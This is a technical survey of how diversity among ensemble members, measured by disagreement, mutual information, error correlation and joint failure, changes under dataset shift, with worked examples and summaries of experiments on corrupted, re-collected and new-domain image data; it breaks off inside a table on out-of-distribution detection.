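# Whether Ensemble Diversity Grows or Collapses Under Dataset Shift

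## Ensembles, dataset shift and four ways to measure diversity

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, that do the same task and whose answers a user combines into one. The members are usually classifiers. Given an input such as a photograph, each member assigns a probability to every possible label, and the user averages these probabilities across members and picks the label with the highest average. People build ensembles because the average tends to make fewer mistakes than a typical member, and because disagreement works as a warning, since at least one member must be wrong when two give the same photograph different labels.

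Both uses depend on the members differing from one another. Those differences are easiest to measure in-distribution, on test data from the same source as the training data. In use, the source can change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, a lens fogs up, or a wildlife survey moves to another forest. Any such difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is a dataset shift, and the new inputs are out-of-distribution. Under a shift, the members might disagree more, which would strengthen the warning as the need for it grows. They might also all give the same wrong answer, in which case five models would protect the user little better than one. Published experiments appear to support both outcomes, partly because researchers have measured different things under the name of diversity.

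### Why averaging needs different errors

Suppose the right answer to a numerical question is 10 and two members answer 8 and 12. Each has a squared error of 4, and their average has none. If both answer 12, so does the average, and the second member has added nothing. Krogh and Vedelsby turned this into an identity in 1994, which Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, take as their starting point:

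squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their own average

The subtracted term is the spread. It cannot be negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the members' average squared error. The spread measures how much error the averaging removes, but it doesn't depend on the true answer, so it doesn't measure how much error the members have in common. Members that answer 14 and 18 have a spread of 4, the same as members that answer 8 and 12, yet the average of 14 and 18 misses by 6 and has a squared error of 36.

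Wood and colleagues stress that the identity holds only for squared error and a plain average. A close counterpart holds for classifiers that output probabilities, if error is measured by the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ensemble's Brier score is lower than the average of its members' scores by exactly the variance of their probabilities. No such simple subtraction exists when error is a count of right and wrong labels, and the effect of diversity then depends on the true labels.

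Voting follows the same logic. Under Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, adding jurors makes the majority more reliable if they decide independently and each is right more than half the time. If three ensemble members err independently on 20% of yes-or-no questions each, their majority is wrong on 10.4%. If they always err together, the majority is wrong on 20%. If a shift raises each member's error to 60% and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 64.8%, which is worse than if the members always erred together.

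### What a seed changes

Most of the experiments below use deep ensembles, following Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several neural networks that have the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. The members of a mixed ensemble also differ in architecture, training objective or training data. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, one network misclassified 22.2% of test images, five together misclassified 19.1%, and ten misclassified 18.7%, so most of the gain came from the first five.

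A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices. It sets the starting values of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order of the training examples. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, varied these two separately and found that the starting weights account for more of the disagreement between networks' predictions than the order does. Two networks with different starting weights finish with weights about as unrelated as two random directions in space. They reach similar accuracy but make different predictions on a considerable share of test images.

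Most of the training setup stays the same when the seed changes. Members of a deep ensemble share an architecture, an objective, images and labels, including the mistaken labels. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried to make members differ more with an older technique called bagging, which trains each network on its own random resample of the data. This hurt performance, apparently because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The standard recipe therefore produces accurate members that still have a great deal in common.

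### The intuition under test

Many flexible curves drawn through the same twenty points have to agree near those points, but they fan out farther away. A similar argument suggests that even such similar networks should disagree more under a shift, because away from the training data their predictions should be, as Abe and colleagues put it, "less constrained by their shared training data". They state this in order to test it, and the evidence they found against a strong version of it comes later. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) builds an ensemble directly on the idea. The method takes one trained network, randomly perturbs a hidden layer, and then adjusts the next layer so that outputs on a familiar sample barely change. The resulting predictors agree on that sample and remain free to disagree elsewhere.

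Ensemble members can still agree under dataset shift. Curves that all flatten out at the edges will extrapolate alike, and networks with the same architecture and data may have learned the same patterns. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a work on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that members that converge to highly correlated solutions show little spread even where their shared prediction is inaccurate.

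In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) show how this can happen, using three networks trained to predict the outcome of a simulated robot pushing a block. They point out that the usual intuition assumes both that spread will be wide where training data was thin and that a change in the world will make the input look unfamiliar. People often leave the second assumption unstated, and here it failed. When the floor became slippery, the error in the predicted block position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A change of lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. This happened because the networks ignored how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so none of them had a basis for detecting a slippery floor. One simulated task with three rather undertrained networks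 can't establish how common the pattern is, but it does show that disagreement can fall as error rises, as well as rise too little.

### Four kinds of shift

Researchers have tested the intuition on shifts that differ a good deal in what they change.

**Synthetic corruption.** An experimenter damages ordinary test images by computer, leaving the correct labels unchanged. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard sets in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of damage, including motion blur, fog, frost and JPEG compression, at five severities each, which makes 75 versions of the ImageNet validation images. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The severity scale lets an experimenter measure how diversity changes as the damage gets worse. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*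 (2026), a deep ensemble's accuracy falls from 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 to 57.5% at the highest severity.

**Re-collected test sets** contain new images that have not been artificially corrupted. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedures for gathering and labelling images as closely as they could, and obtained 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.1) and 10,000 for ImageNet (ImageNetV2). Accuracy still fell, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 11 to 14 on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, because they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates.

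In a **change of domain**, the inputs come from a different place, time or population. The data usually come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets. In one of them, Camelyon17, the task is to tell whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. Networks trained on slides from some hospitals score 93.2% on other slides from those hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a new one, probably in large part because hospitals stain their slides differently. In another, iWildCam, the task is to identify the species in camera-trap photographs. The score, which weights rare and common species equally, falls from 47.0 to 31.0 on photographs from new cameras.

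The extreme case of dataset shift is an input that belongs to no known class, so no available label is right. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. An unfamiliar input that resembles a familiar one can lead the members to give the same answer.

In all such comparisons, some of the extra disagreement after a shift may have nothing to do with unfamiliarity, because the new test set may contain harder images, which divide ensemble members in-distribution too. For several datasets, Koh and colleagues check for this by also training networks on a mixture that includes the new domain. If those networks do well, the new inputs were unfamiliar to the original networks rather than too hard to classify. Papers also often report the spread in accuracy between training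 runs, but this is weak evidence about diversity, since two networks that each score 70% on a new hospital's slides may share all of their errors or none of them. Koh and colleagues found that this spread was about the same in and out of distribution, with average standard deviations of 2.0 points in distribution and 2.6 out of distribution once they set aside two datasets scored on small subgroups.

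### Four measures of diversity

Wood and colleagues count dozens of proposed measures of diversity, and comparisons have not found one that is clearly best. Four are enough to follow the evidence. The disagreement rate and mutual information need only the members' outputs. Error correlation and the joint failure rate also need the correct answers, which operators seldom have for a new kind of input.

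The **disagreement rate** is the share of inputs on which two members give different labels. Agreement is one minus this rate. For larger ensembles, researchers average the rate over pairs. The rate ignores confidence, so if the only labels are "cat" and "dog", a member that puts 51% on "cat" and one that puts 49% on it count as a full disagreement.

**Mutual information** uses the probabilities. It starts from entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability: 0 bits when one label has all of it, 1 bit when two labels have half each. The definition is

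mutual information = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

Some authors call the same quantity the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) rearranges it to show that the ensemble's total uncertainty, or total entropy, is the sum of the doubt inside each member and the doubt that comes from members differing. The cat-and-dog pair above has a mutual information of about 0.0003 bits. A pair that puts 90% and 60% on "cat" agrees on the label but scores 0.09 bits. If both members put 50% on each label, total uncertainty is at its maximum but mutual information is zero, because the members don't differ. In the paper's simulations, where reviewers could check a tenth of all cases, ranking cases by mutual information alone caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the ensemble's errors than ranking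 them by total entropy.

**Error correlation** measures how much more often two members err on the same inputs than independent errors at their error rates would produce. If each errs at rate *e* and both err together at rate *J*, it is

(*J* − *e*²) / (*e*(1 − *e*))

Independent errors give 0, and errors that always coincide give 1.

The **joint failure rate** is *J* itself, the share of inputs on which two or more members are wrong, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. It is the most directly relevant measure for anyone who keeps a second model as a backup.

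Joint failure rate and error correlation compare predictions with correct answers, so they don't work for inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Every label the models can predict for these inputs is wrong, so the joint failure rate is always 100% and error correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero). Experiments on these inputs can only report disagreement or mutual information.

### Two classifiers before and after a shift

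An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Two classifiers label the same images, and each errs on 5% of them in-distribution and 40% after a shift, roughly the drop in accuracy that *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* reports for severe corruption. In the example, the classifiers also disagree with each other as often as each one errs, which often happens in-distribution with networks that differ only in seed.

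| | In-distribution | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 93% | 45% |
| Exactly one right | 4% | 30% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 2% | 15% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 1% | 10% |
| **Error rate of each** | 5% | 40% |
| **Disagreement rate** | 5% | 40% |
| **Joint failure rate** | 3% | 25% |
| **Error correlation** | 0.58 | 0.38 |

Disagreement has risen eightfold, and error correlation has fallen from (0.03 − 0.0025) / 0.0475 ≈ 0.58 to (0.25 − 0.16) / 0.24 ≈ 0.38. By both measures the pair has become more diverse. Mutual information requires probabilities, which the table lacks, but if each classifier always assigns all its probability to one label, it equals 1 bit per disagreement and rises from 0.05 to 0.40 bits per image. However, both classifiers are now wrong on 25% of images, up from 3%, so each is a much worse backup for the other.

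The measures are consistent because error correlation compares joint failure with the rate expected by chance, which rises with the error rate. At 5% error, two independent classifiers would both fail on 0.25% of images, while the real pair does so on 3%, twelve times as often. At 40% error, independent classifiers would both fail on 16% of images, and the real pair does so only about 1.6 times as often. Even if the shift had made the errors completely independent, joint failure would still have risen from 3% to 16%, because each classifier is wrong much more often.

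Other ways of adjusting for error give different results. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, divide the disagreement rate by the average error rate and show that majority voting helps when this ratio is high. With ten possible labels, their result guarantees a gain only when the ratio exceeds about 1.44. In the example the ratio is 1 both before and after the shift, so by this measure diversity has not changed. Fort and colleagues also calculate how often two classifiers would disagree if their errors were unrelated. For ten labels, their formula gives 9.7% before the shift and 62.2% after. The pair's actual disagreement rises from 51% of that benchmark to 64%, a modest increase compared with the eightfold rise in the raw disagreement rate.

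Disagreement keeps some value as a warning after the shift, when it occurs on 40% of images, but agreement becomes a much poorer sign that an answer is right. Before the shift, an operator who accepted every answer on which the classifiers agreed would have been wrong on about 2% of them (2 in 95). After the shift, the same policy is wrong on 25% (15 in 60). *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) discusses methods that use the change in two models' disagreement under a shift, here 35 percentage points, to bound error or to test whether the shift is harmful. This is a sensible use of disagreement, because a rise in it is good evidence that something has gone wrong.

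### How much disagreement can rule out

Error and disagreement rates together set a floor under shared mistakes. Take any input on which the first member is wrong. Either the second member gives a different answer, and the input counts towards the disagreement rate, or it gives the same wrong answer. The first member's errors therefore cannot outnumber the disagreements and the shared wrong answers put together. For two members with equal error rates,

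same-wrong-answer rate ≥ error rate − disagreement rate

If the error rates differ, the formula can use the larger one. When they are equal, the same-wrong-answer rate exceeds the floor by exactly half the share of inputs on which only one member is right. In the example, the floor is zero both before and after the shift, so the actual rates are 2% and 15%, half of 4% and half of 30%. Disagreement can therefore rise as fast as error even when the members make many identical mistakes, although they need not make any.

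The joint failure rate has a higher minimum, because members can fail together while giving different wrong answers. It is at least the error rate minus half the disagreement rate, and it equals that figure when there are only two possible labels. An operator who knew only that the two classifiers each err on 40% of images and disagree on 40% could conclude that they fail together on at least 20%.

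The lower bound on identical mistakes matters when two members disagree less often than each of them errs. If each errs on 40% of inputs and they disagree on only 25%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 15%.

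## Networks that differ only in seed, tested on corrupted images

Most of the evidence that diversity grows comes from deep ensembles tested on corrupted or unfamiliar images. Much of it is indirect, because the early experiments measured whether an ensemble becomes less confident when it should, and readers have to infer from the results how much its members differed.

### Doubt about unknown classes

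Besides the test with digits and letters, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and tested them on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They also trained networks on ImageNet's dogs and tested them on its other images. The entropy of the averaged prediction was high on these unfamiliar inputs, as it should be, and rose as they added networks. On the letters it rose much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less computation and draws several predictions from one network by switching off random units each time. Dropout's predictions for some of the letters remained almost certain.

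The rise in entropy as networks are added is more informative than its level. A single network has no other members to differ from, so all of its entropy is its own uncertainty. Adding networks doesn't change the members' average uncertainty, apart from chance, so any entropy gained by the averaged prediction must be mutual information. Mutual information can't exceed total entropy, which stayed low on the digits. The networks therefore differed more on letters than on digits. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues published histograms rather than averages for this test, so their results show the direction of the change but not its size.

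Another of their results shows that the spread between members can understate the ensemble's error. Five networks each predicted the release year of songs, and the researchers used the spread of the five predictions to draw ranges that should have contained the true year 80% of the time. The ranges contained it only 20% of the time, even though the test data was in-distribution.

### Calibration as corruption gets worse

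Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made this occasional kind of test systematic. They compared ten-network ensembles with single networks and several other methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 16 types of corruption at five severities, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. Their main interest was calibration. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top label, and a well-calibrated classifier is right on, for example, about 70% of the inputs where its confidence is 70%. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

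Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption became more severe, but much less so for ensembles. The median calibration error across the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 was 0.127 for a single network and 0.037 for the ensemble. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.102 and 0.032. Doubling the filters in a single network brought no such gain at medium and high severities, so extra capacity doesn't explain the ensemble's advantage. The first five networks provided most of the benefit, although ensembles of up to 50 did still better.

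Better calibration is a sign that an ensemble's members disagree. The top probability in an average can't be higher than the average of the members' top probabilities, and the two are equal only when all members favour the same label. If ten overconfident networks chose the same label for every image, their average would have the same accuracy and mean confidence as a typical member, so it would be just as overconfident. An ensemble can be less overconfident than its members only if they choose different labels for some images, which lowers its mean confidence and can also raise its accuracy.

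A comparison with temperature scaling supports this reading. Temperature scaling softens a single network's probabilities by a fixed factor tuned on in-distribution data. On the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, its median calibration error was 0.049, not much worse than the ensemble's. At the upper quartile, where corruption does more harm, its error was 0.180, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble. An ensemble can become less confident on unfamiliar inputs as its members disagree more, while temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input.

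The calibration result has also held for newer networks. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* repeated the CIFAR-10 protocol with four ResNet-18 networks, a standard type of image classifier. These networks trained for 75 passes through the data, compared with 200 for Ovadia and colleagues, and the results closely matched the earlier ones in and out of distribution. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) tested a pretrained vision transformer, a more recent design, on ImageNet-C. The single model's calibration error rose from 4% to 10% with severity, while a deep ensemble's stayed at about 1–2%. A method that uses less compute by simulating an ensemble inside one network did equally well there, so good calibration under corruption doesn't require separately trained members.

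### How much the spread grew

Ovadia and colleagues didn't measure disagreement between networks, but it can be estimated from their published Brier scores. An ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average score by exactly the variance of their probabilities, so the difference between a single network's score and the ensemble's is roughly that variance. The estimate is rough because one network stands in for the average of ten, and because the published quartiles for the single network and the ensemble may not come from the same corruptions.

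| Damaged versions of | Quartile | One network | Ensemble | Estimated spread | Spread as share of one network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lower | 0.243 | 0.165 | 0.078 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.425 | 0.299 | 0.126 | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper | 0.747 | 0.572 | 0.175 | 23% |
| ImageNet | Lower | 0.553 | 0.503 | 0.050 | 9% |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.066 | 9% |
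| ImageNet | Upper | 0.914 | 0.835 | 0.079 | 9% |

In these figures, diversity measured as spread increases with corruption on both datasets, but no faster than error. On CIFAR-10, the spread more than doubles between the milder and the harsher corruptions, while the single network's error triples, so averaging removes a smaller share of that error. On ImageNet, spread and error grow at about the same pace.

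Results outside images were more mixed. In a test on advertising clicks, Ovadia and colleagues replaced a growing share of the input categories with random ones. The ensemble had a better Brier score than a single network but was no better calibrated (median error 0.100 against 0.097). They also trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles did best of all the methods, yet fewer than 65% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were correct. For ten members to average 90% on a label, at least nine must give it half or more of their probability, so in more than a third of these answers nearly all the members favoured the same wrong label.

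### Independent runs against variants of one run

Fort and colleagues tried to explain why deep ensembles had done so well in these comparisons. Several of the competing methods train one network and then produce variants of it, which takes far less computation than training ten. They hypothesized that such variants are all nearly the same classifier, while separate training runs produce different ones.

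To test it they trained networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and compared them with variants sampled around a single run in four ways:

- stepping away from the trained weights in random directions;
- applying dropout to the trained network;
- drawing each weight separately from a bell curve fitted to its recent values in training (a diagonal Gaussian);
- drawing the weights jointly, along the few directions in which they had recently varied most (a low-rank Gaussian).

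They also saved copies of the network at different points in one training run. For each pair of networks, they measured the share of test images on which the predicted labels differed. They then divided this share by the error rate of the sampled network, because a less accurate network can differ on more images.

Distance in weights was a poor guide to difference in predictions. Variants of a network could lie far from the original and still label nearly every image the same way, and variants that differed more in their predictions were less accurate. Independently trained networks were both accurate and different, and their advantage over the variants was larger on harder datasets and with stronger networks. They still disagreed less than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. A winding path through weight space connected two independently trained networks, and along it the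 predictions changed but accuracy barely did.

For dataset shift they took five predictors of each kind and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions on CIFAR-10-C as corruption increased. Independent runs diverged most, and their lead over the variants was larger under corruption than on clean images. They published this result as a graph. For SVHN, where house numbers confront a network that knows only animals and vehicles, they gave figures:

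| Source of the five predictors | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one run | 0.155 |
| Different points along one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian around one run | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian around one run | 0.034 |

These values can be compared with one another but not with mutual information from other work. Mutual information averages each member's divergence from the ensemble's prediction, but the formula that Fort and colleagues print sums the divergences, which would make the result five times as large for five members. Summing does not change the ratios between the values. Independent runs diverged two and a half times as much as points along one run and eleven times as much as samples drawn by the narrowest method.

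The SVHN figures compare methods on the same unfamiliar data, so on their own they don't establish that diversity grew. They do show that the amount of diversity under shift depends heavily on how the members were produced. Replacing five training runs with five variants of one run can yield members that look distinct by their weights but give nearly the same predictions when the data change.

### Starting weights or data order

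In the experiments of Fort and colleagues, starting weights mattered more than data order, although the influence of data order grew at higher learning rates (when each training step changes the weights more). Later work suggests that the ranking also depends on how long the networks train. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) used separate seeds for the starting weights, the data order, and the random cropping and flipping of images, then varied one seed at a time. After four passes through CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights produced about a quarter less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 passes, varying any one of them produced almost as much variance as varying all three. The standard deviation was 0.158 percentage points when only the starting weights varied and 0.160 when all three did.

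Jordan tested an even smaller change, multiplying a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training and keeping everything else the same. After 128 passes, the altered network and its twin disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with different seeds. Summers and Dinneen had reported similar sensitivity in 2021. Training seems to amplify any difference, so it makes little sense to attribute the disagreement between fully trained networks to one source of randomness. These measurements are all in-distribution, and starting weights may regain some importance under a shift.

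### Accuracy across a thousand seeds

Even if different seeds produce different classifiers, those classifiers are about equally accurate in-distribution. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 passes each and split the test set in two. The quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck with particular images.

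To separate luck from quality, Jordan uses the networks' record on each image. Suppose a share *p* of all networks gets a certain image wrong. Whether a given network does so is then like the toss of a biased coin, with variance *p*(1 − *p*). If all these coins were independent of one another, the networks' test scores would still vary a little, by an amount that anyone can calculate. Any variance beyond that amount reflects real differences in quality. With *n* test images,

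true variance = *n*/(*n* − 1) × [observed variance − (1/*n*²) × sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the images]

The factor in front is nearly 1 for a large test set. The scores of 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.118 percentage points on the standard validation set. Removing the variance due to the coin tosses leaves a standard deviation of 0.034 points, so the tosses accounted for about nine-tenths of the variance.

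Independence here means that a network's errors on different images are unrelated. The errors of two members can still be correlated, because both may often fail on the same images. Jordan gives the example of two CIFAR-10 images, which 36.2% and 60.7% of the networks labelled correctly. A network that got one right was no more likely to get the other right. But the first image is hard for all of the networks, so any two of them will often both get it wrong.

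Under a shift, the networks show real differences in quality. Jordan ran the same 1,000 networks on four other test sets. The true standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.071 points on ImageNetV2, whose images closely resemble ImageNet's. It was 0.179 on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions, 0.181 on ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like pictures, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. With a standard deviation of 0.257, 50 training runs will on average include two networks whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. A seed that did well on one of these sets usually had no advantage on another. The only sizeable correlation was between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where accuracy on one set explained just 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other.

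Even this wider spread in accuracy is weak evidence about how often networks disagree on single images, because two networks can err on different images and still have the same accuracy. Pairs of fully trained CIFAR-10 networks disagreed on about 5% of images, while their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points. Jordan proves that the true variance in accuracy equals the average covariance between a network's errors on two different images. The variance therefore rises only when a network that misclassifies one image is slightly more likely to misclassify another. The ImageNet-Sketch figure is evidence that networks trained with different seeds differ in some general trait that affects their accuracy on sketches.

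Jordan writes that it is unknown why such traits show up under a shift. One possible explanation is a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), who analysed a simple linear classifier. Training doesn't correct the classifier's weights for features that never occur in the training data, so these weights still partly depend on their random starting values and affect its predictions when such features appear. The theory predicts more variance on sketches than on ImageNetV2, which is what Jordan found.

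Seeds can matter far more for other properties. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined certified robustness, which is whether a mathematical proof can guarantee that no small change to an input alters the network's answer. Across ten seeds, its standard deviation was 28.8 percentage points, and the best and worst seeds were 83 points apart. Seeds that did well kept some of their advantage on new test data, with correlations of 96.3% on one dataset and 45.5% on another. This isn't dataset shift, but it is another case where networks with nearly equal test accuracy differ considerably on a property that nobody had selected for.

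### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat this as a general weakness in how people build models. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. Because these predictors have similar test accuracy, the choice among them is in effect arbitrary, and it may matter a lot once the data change.

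They contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, in which a misleading feature helps predict the training labels. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the picture, so any network that made the best use of the training data would have relied on it. Identically trained networks should share the defects caused by structural failure but differ in those caused by underspecification. Whether an ensemble's members disagree or make the same errors under a shift therefore depends partly on which problem is present.

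D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in seed. Their mean accuracy on the validation set was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the standard deviation was 0.3 points for changed brightness, 0.7 for motion blur, 0.8 for changed contrast and 2.4 for pixelation, where mean accuracy was only 19.7%. A network's validation accuracy did not predict its accuracy on the corrupted images.

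They also measured disagreement directly, and the results are some of the clearest evidence that it grows. Pairs of networks gave different labels to 16.0% of ImageNet's validation images and to 50.9% of ObjectNet's. Part of the increase comes from the choice of objects, since ObjectNet covers only 113 of the ImageNet categories and the networks already disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs from those categories. With the categories matched, disagreement roughly doubled. Among 30 larger networks that started from one shared pretrained network, and so had less room to differ, it more than doubled, from 9.4% to 25.3%.

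The same figures give a lower bound on joint failure, where both networks in a pair are wrong. The ResNet-50 networks erred on 74.1% of ObjectNet images on average. Subtracting the disagreement rate shows that a typical pair gave the same wrong label on at least 23% of images, and subtracting half the disagreement rate shows that both were wrong on at least 48%. On the full ImageNet validation set, the joint failure rate can't have been higher than the error rate, 24.1%. Joint failure therefore at least doubled from ImageNet to ObjectNet, while disagreement tripled.

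### Medical images

D'Amour and colleagues ran similar tests on medical classifiers, but with only ten networks per set and mainly measuring accuracy. The first set graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the seed of their final training stage, and were tested on a type of camera absent from the training data. Their scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the new camera's smaller number of images doesn't fully explain the difference. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth, so a hospital that tested them only on familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

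The second set identified skin conditions, and the evidence from it is weaker. Accuracy varied more between networks for some skin types than overall, but the variation looked larger than chance for only one of the four types the researchers checked (*p* = 0.03). They call the result exploratory. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, once a comparison allows for variation between seeds, a larger margin is needed to establish that one medical imaging model outperforms another.

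*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a more recent experiment, measured disagreement directly. Three networks that differed in seed outlined brain tumours in 271 scans, with synthetic damage of increasing severity. Disagreement rose by about 23% under severe bias (uneven brightness across the scan) and 31% under severe blur, while a single network's confidence hardly changed even as its outlines got worse. Accuracy fell by only a small amount in absolute terms, so disagreement responded to fairly mild harm. It was better at flagging a damaged scan than at locating the mistakes within it, since the points where the networks disagreed matched their errors less closely as severity increased.

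## Whether the added disagreement is more than lower confidence

In the brain-tumour experiment, disagreement rose while a single network's confidence hardly changed. More often, a shift raises disagreement and also lowers each network's confidence. Unsure networks tend to disagree even on familiar images, so the extra disagreement might be a by-product of lower confidence, which an operator could measure with a single network. Abe and colleagues tested this by comparing familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally unsure on average. Their result concerns disagreement at a given level of confidence, whereas most of the growth reported so far was in disagreement that had not been adjusted for confidence.

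### Two parts of an ensemble's uncertainty

Abe and colleagues score the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. The score is 0 when one label has all the probability. With C possible labels it peaks at 1 − 1/C, when all labels have equal shares. For an ensemble,

uncertainty of the averaged prediction = variance between members + average uncertainty of the members

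The variance here is the variance across members in the probability they give each label, summed over the labels. The identity holds because any variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Summed over the labels, the average of the squared probabilities is one minus the members' average uncertainty, and the square of the average probability is one minus the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The variance is therefore the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the members' average uncertainty.

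If one ensemble member puts 90% on "cat" and another puts 60%, with the rest on "dog", their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.48, which average 0.33. The averaged prediction, 75% "cat", has an uncertainty of 0.375, and the 0.045 difference is the variance between the members. Abe and colleagues also ran their tests with mutual information, which comes from the same kind of split of uncertainty.

An ensemble's uncertainty usually rises on unfamiliar data. If it rose only because the members are freer to differ there, shifted images should show more variance than familiar images with the same average uncertainty.

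### Equal uncertainty, nearly equal variance

The test used ten network architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five random seeds. The shifted datasets were CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2, the corrupted sets CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but uses shrunken ImageNet images.

For each image, Abe and colleagues computed the ensemble members' average uncertainty and the variance between members. They fitted smooth curves of expected variance against average uncertainty, one for the familiar images and one for the shifted images, and measured how much more area lay under the shifted curve. To test whether chance could produce the difference, they pooled the two sets of images, shuffled them 100 times and refitted the curves each time.

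In the raw comparison, variance was higher on shifted images, as earlier work had found. At equal average uncertainty, the two curves nearly coincided. The area differed by about 1% in the paper's main examples, a large network tested on CINIC-10 and an older, weaker one tested on ImageNetV2. Most other combinations differed by a few percent or by no more than chance would explain. In some cases, variance rose substantially even at equal uncertainty, as it did for one architecture under the heaviest random noise. These exceptions came mostly from artificial corruption and followed no consistent pattern across architectures.

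The mean variance can grow even if the curve does not change. As an invented example, suppose the variance is 0.01 on images where the members are fairly sure and 0.12 on images where they are unsure. If the share of unsure images rises from 10% to 50%, the mean variance roughly triples, from 0.021 to 0.065, although the variance at each level of certainty is the same as before.

### Why unsure members cannot differ much

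The identity also puts a ceiling on variance. The averaged prediction can't be more uncertain than 1 − 1/C, so

variance between members ≤ 1 − 1/C − average uncertainty of the members

With ten classes and an average uncertainty of 0.85, the variance between members can be at most 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05. A member has an uncertainty of 0.85 if, for example, it puts 31% on one label and divides the rest evenly. If two such members favour different labels, they disagree fully when only their labels are compared, but the variance between them is only 0.028. Two members that are certain of different labels have a variance of 0.5, eighteen times as much.

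Mutual information has a similar ceiling, the logarithm of the number of classes minus the members' average entropy. If a shift makes members unsure enough, both measures must fall. The disagreement rate, which is how often members pick different labels, has no such ceiling, so it can rise on the same data.

Xia and Bouganis (2022) observed the effect in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five ResNet-50 networks from different seeds to recognise 200 ImageNet categories, then tested several scores for detecting images from outside those categories. For each score, they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and counted how many unfamiliar images also passed. The unfamiliar images came from nine datasets, including iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife and plant photographs.

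| Warning score | iNaturalist images missed | Average over nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 59.22% | 62.12% |
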